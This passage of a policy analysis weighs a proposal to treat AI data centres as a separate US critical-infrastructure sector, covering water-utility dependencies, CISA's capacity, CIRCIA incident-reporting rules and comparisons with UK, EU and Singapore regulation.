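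Data centres depend on outside services, so an attacker might stop a well-defended site by breaking into its water supplier. Many of the water systems that supply large clusters of data centres are small local utilities with few IT staff and old control software. In February 2024, CISA reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy and water companies. Different agencies oversee water, energy and information technology, and a think tank found none responsible for the links between them. It wants these agencies to map the dependencies and test them in joint exercises.

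That would be useful, but it doesn't require a new sector. The think tank itself suggests arranging it through a CISA-led agreement between agencies. It also proposes that CISA lead the new sector, but CISA already leads the information-technology sector, to which many data-centre companies belong. The main changes from creating a new sector would be minimum security standards for AI data centres and reporting requirements designed for individual facilities. The standards could require operators to keep cooling controls on a separate network.

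It is unclear whether CISA could manage the extra work. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that the agency had been studying how data-centre failures might spread to sectors such as healthcare, but the work had stopped during a partial government shutdown. The think tank recognises the problem and asks for more money and staff, without which creating a new sector might have little practical effect.

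Companies' objections to CIRCIA also apply to a new sector. Fein and colleagues report that participants in CISA's public meetings feared that too many reports about minor incidents could hide the important ones. Some also warned that a central collection of network designs and unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. In response to concerns about the 72-hour deadline, CISA has said that companies can send a short report first and add details later. It could also ask for fewer technical details, though that would make the reports less useful for spotting a shared flaw.

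Duplicate rules are a more serious concern because staff have to complete the forms while still dealing with the attack. AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes a panel held by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, which heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, with different deadlines and definitions. An AI data centre with its own power station could face the same problem. CIRCIA allows a company to skip the report to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another agency under a suitable sharing agreement. However, the proposed rule did not name any existing report that would qualify. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials had paid "a lot of attention"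 to fitting the final rule into existing requirements.

The British experience suggests that critical-infrastructure status achieves little by itself. UK data centres have had it for more than two years and still have no specific duty to report cyber incidents, while the EU's NIS2 imposes one without creating a separate sector for AI. In the US, completing the CIRCIA rule would probably improve the record of incidents sooner than adding a sector, since the rule is already in its final review. Security standards would need a further decision, and in April Bloomberg Government found no sign that the Trump administration wanted any specifically for data centres.

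Singapore's parliament passed a law in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres to hold a licence and meet security and resilience rules (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore.
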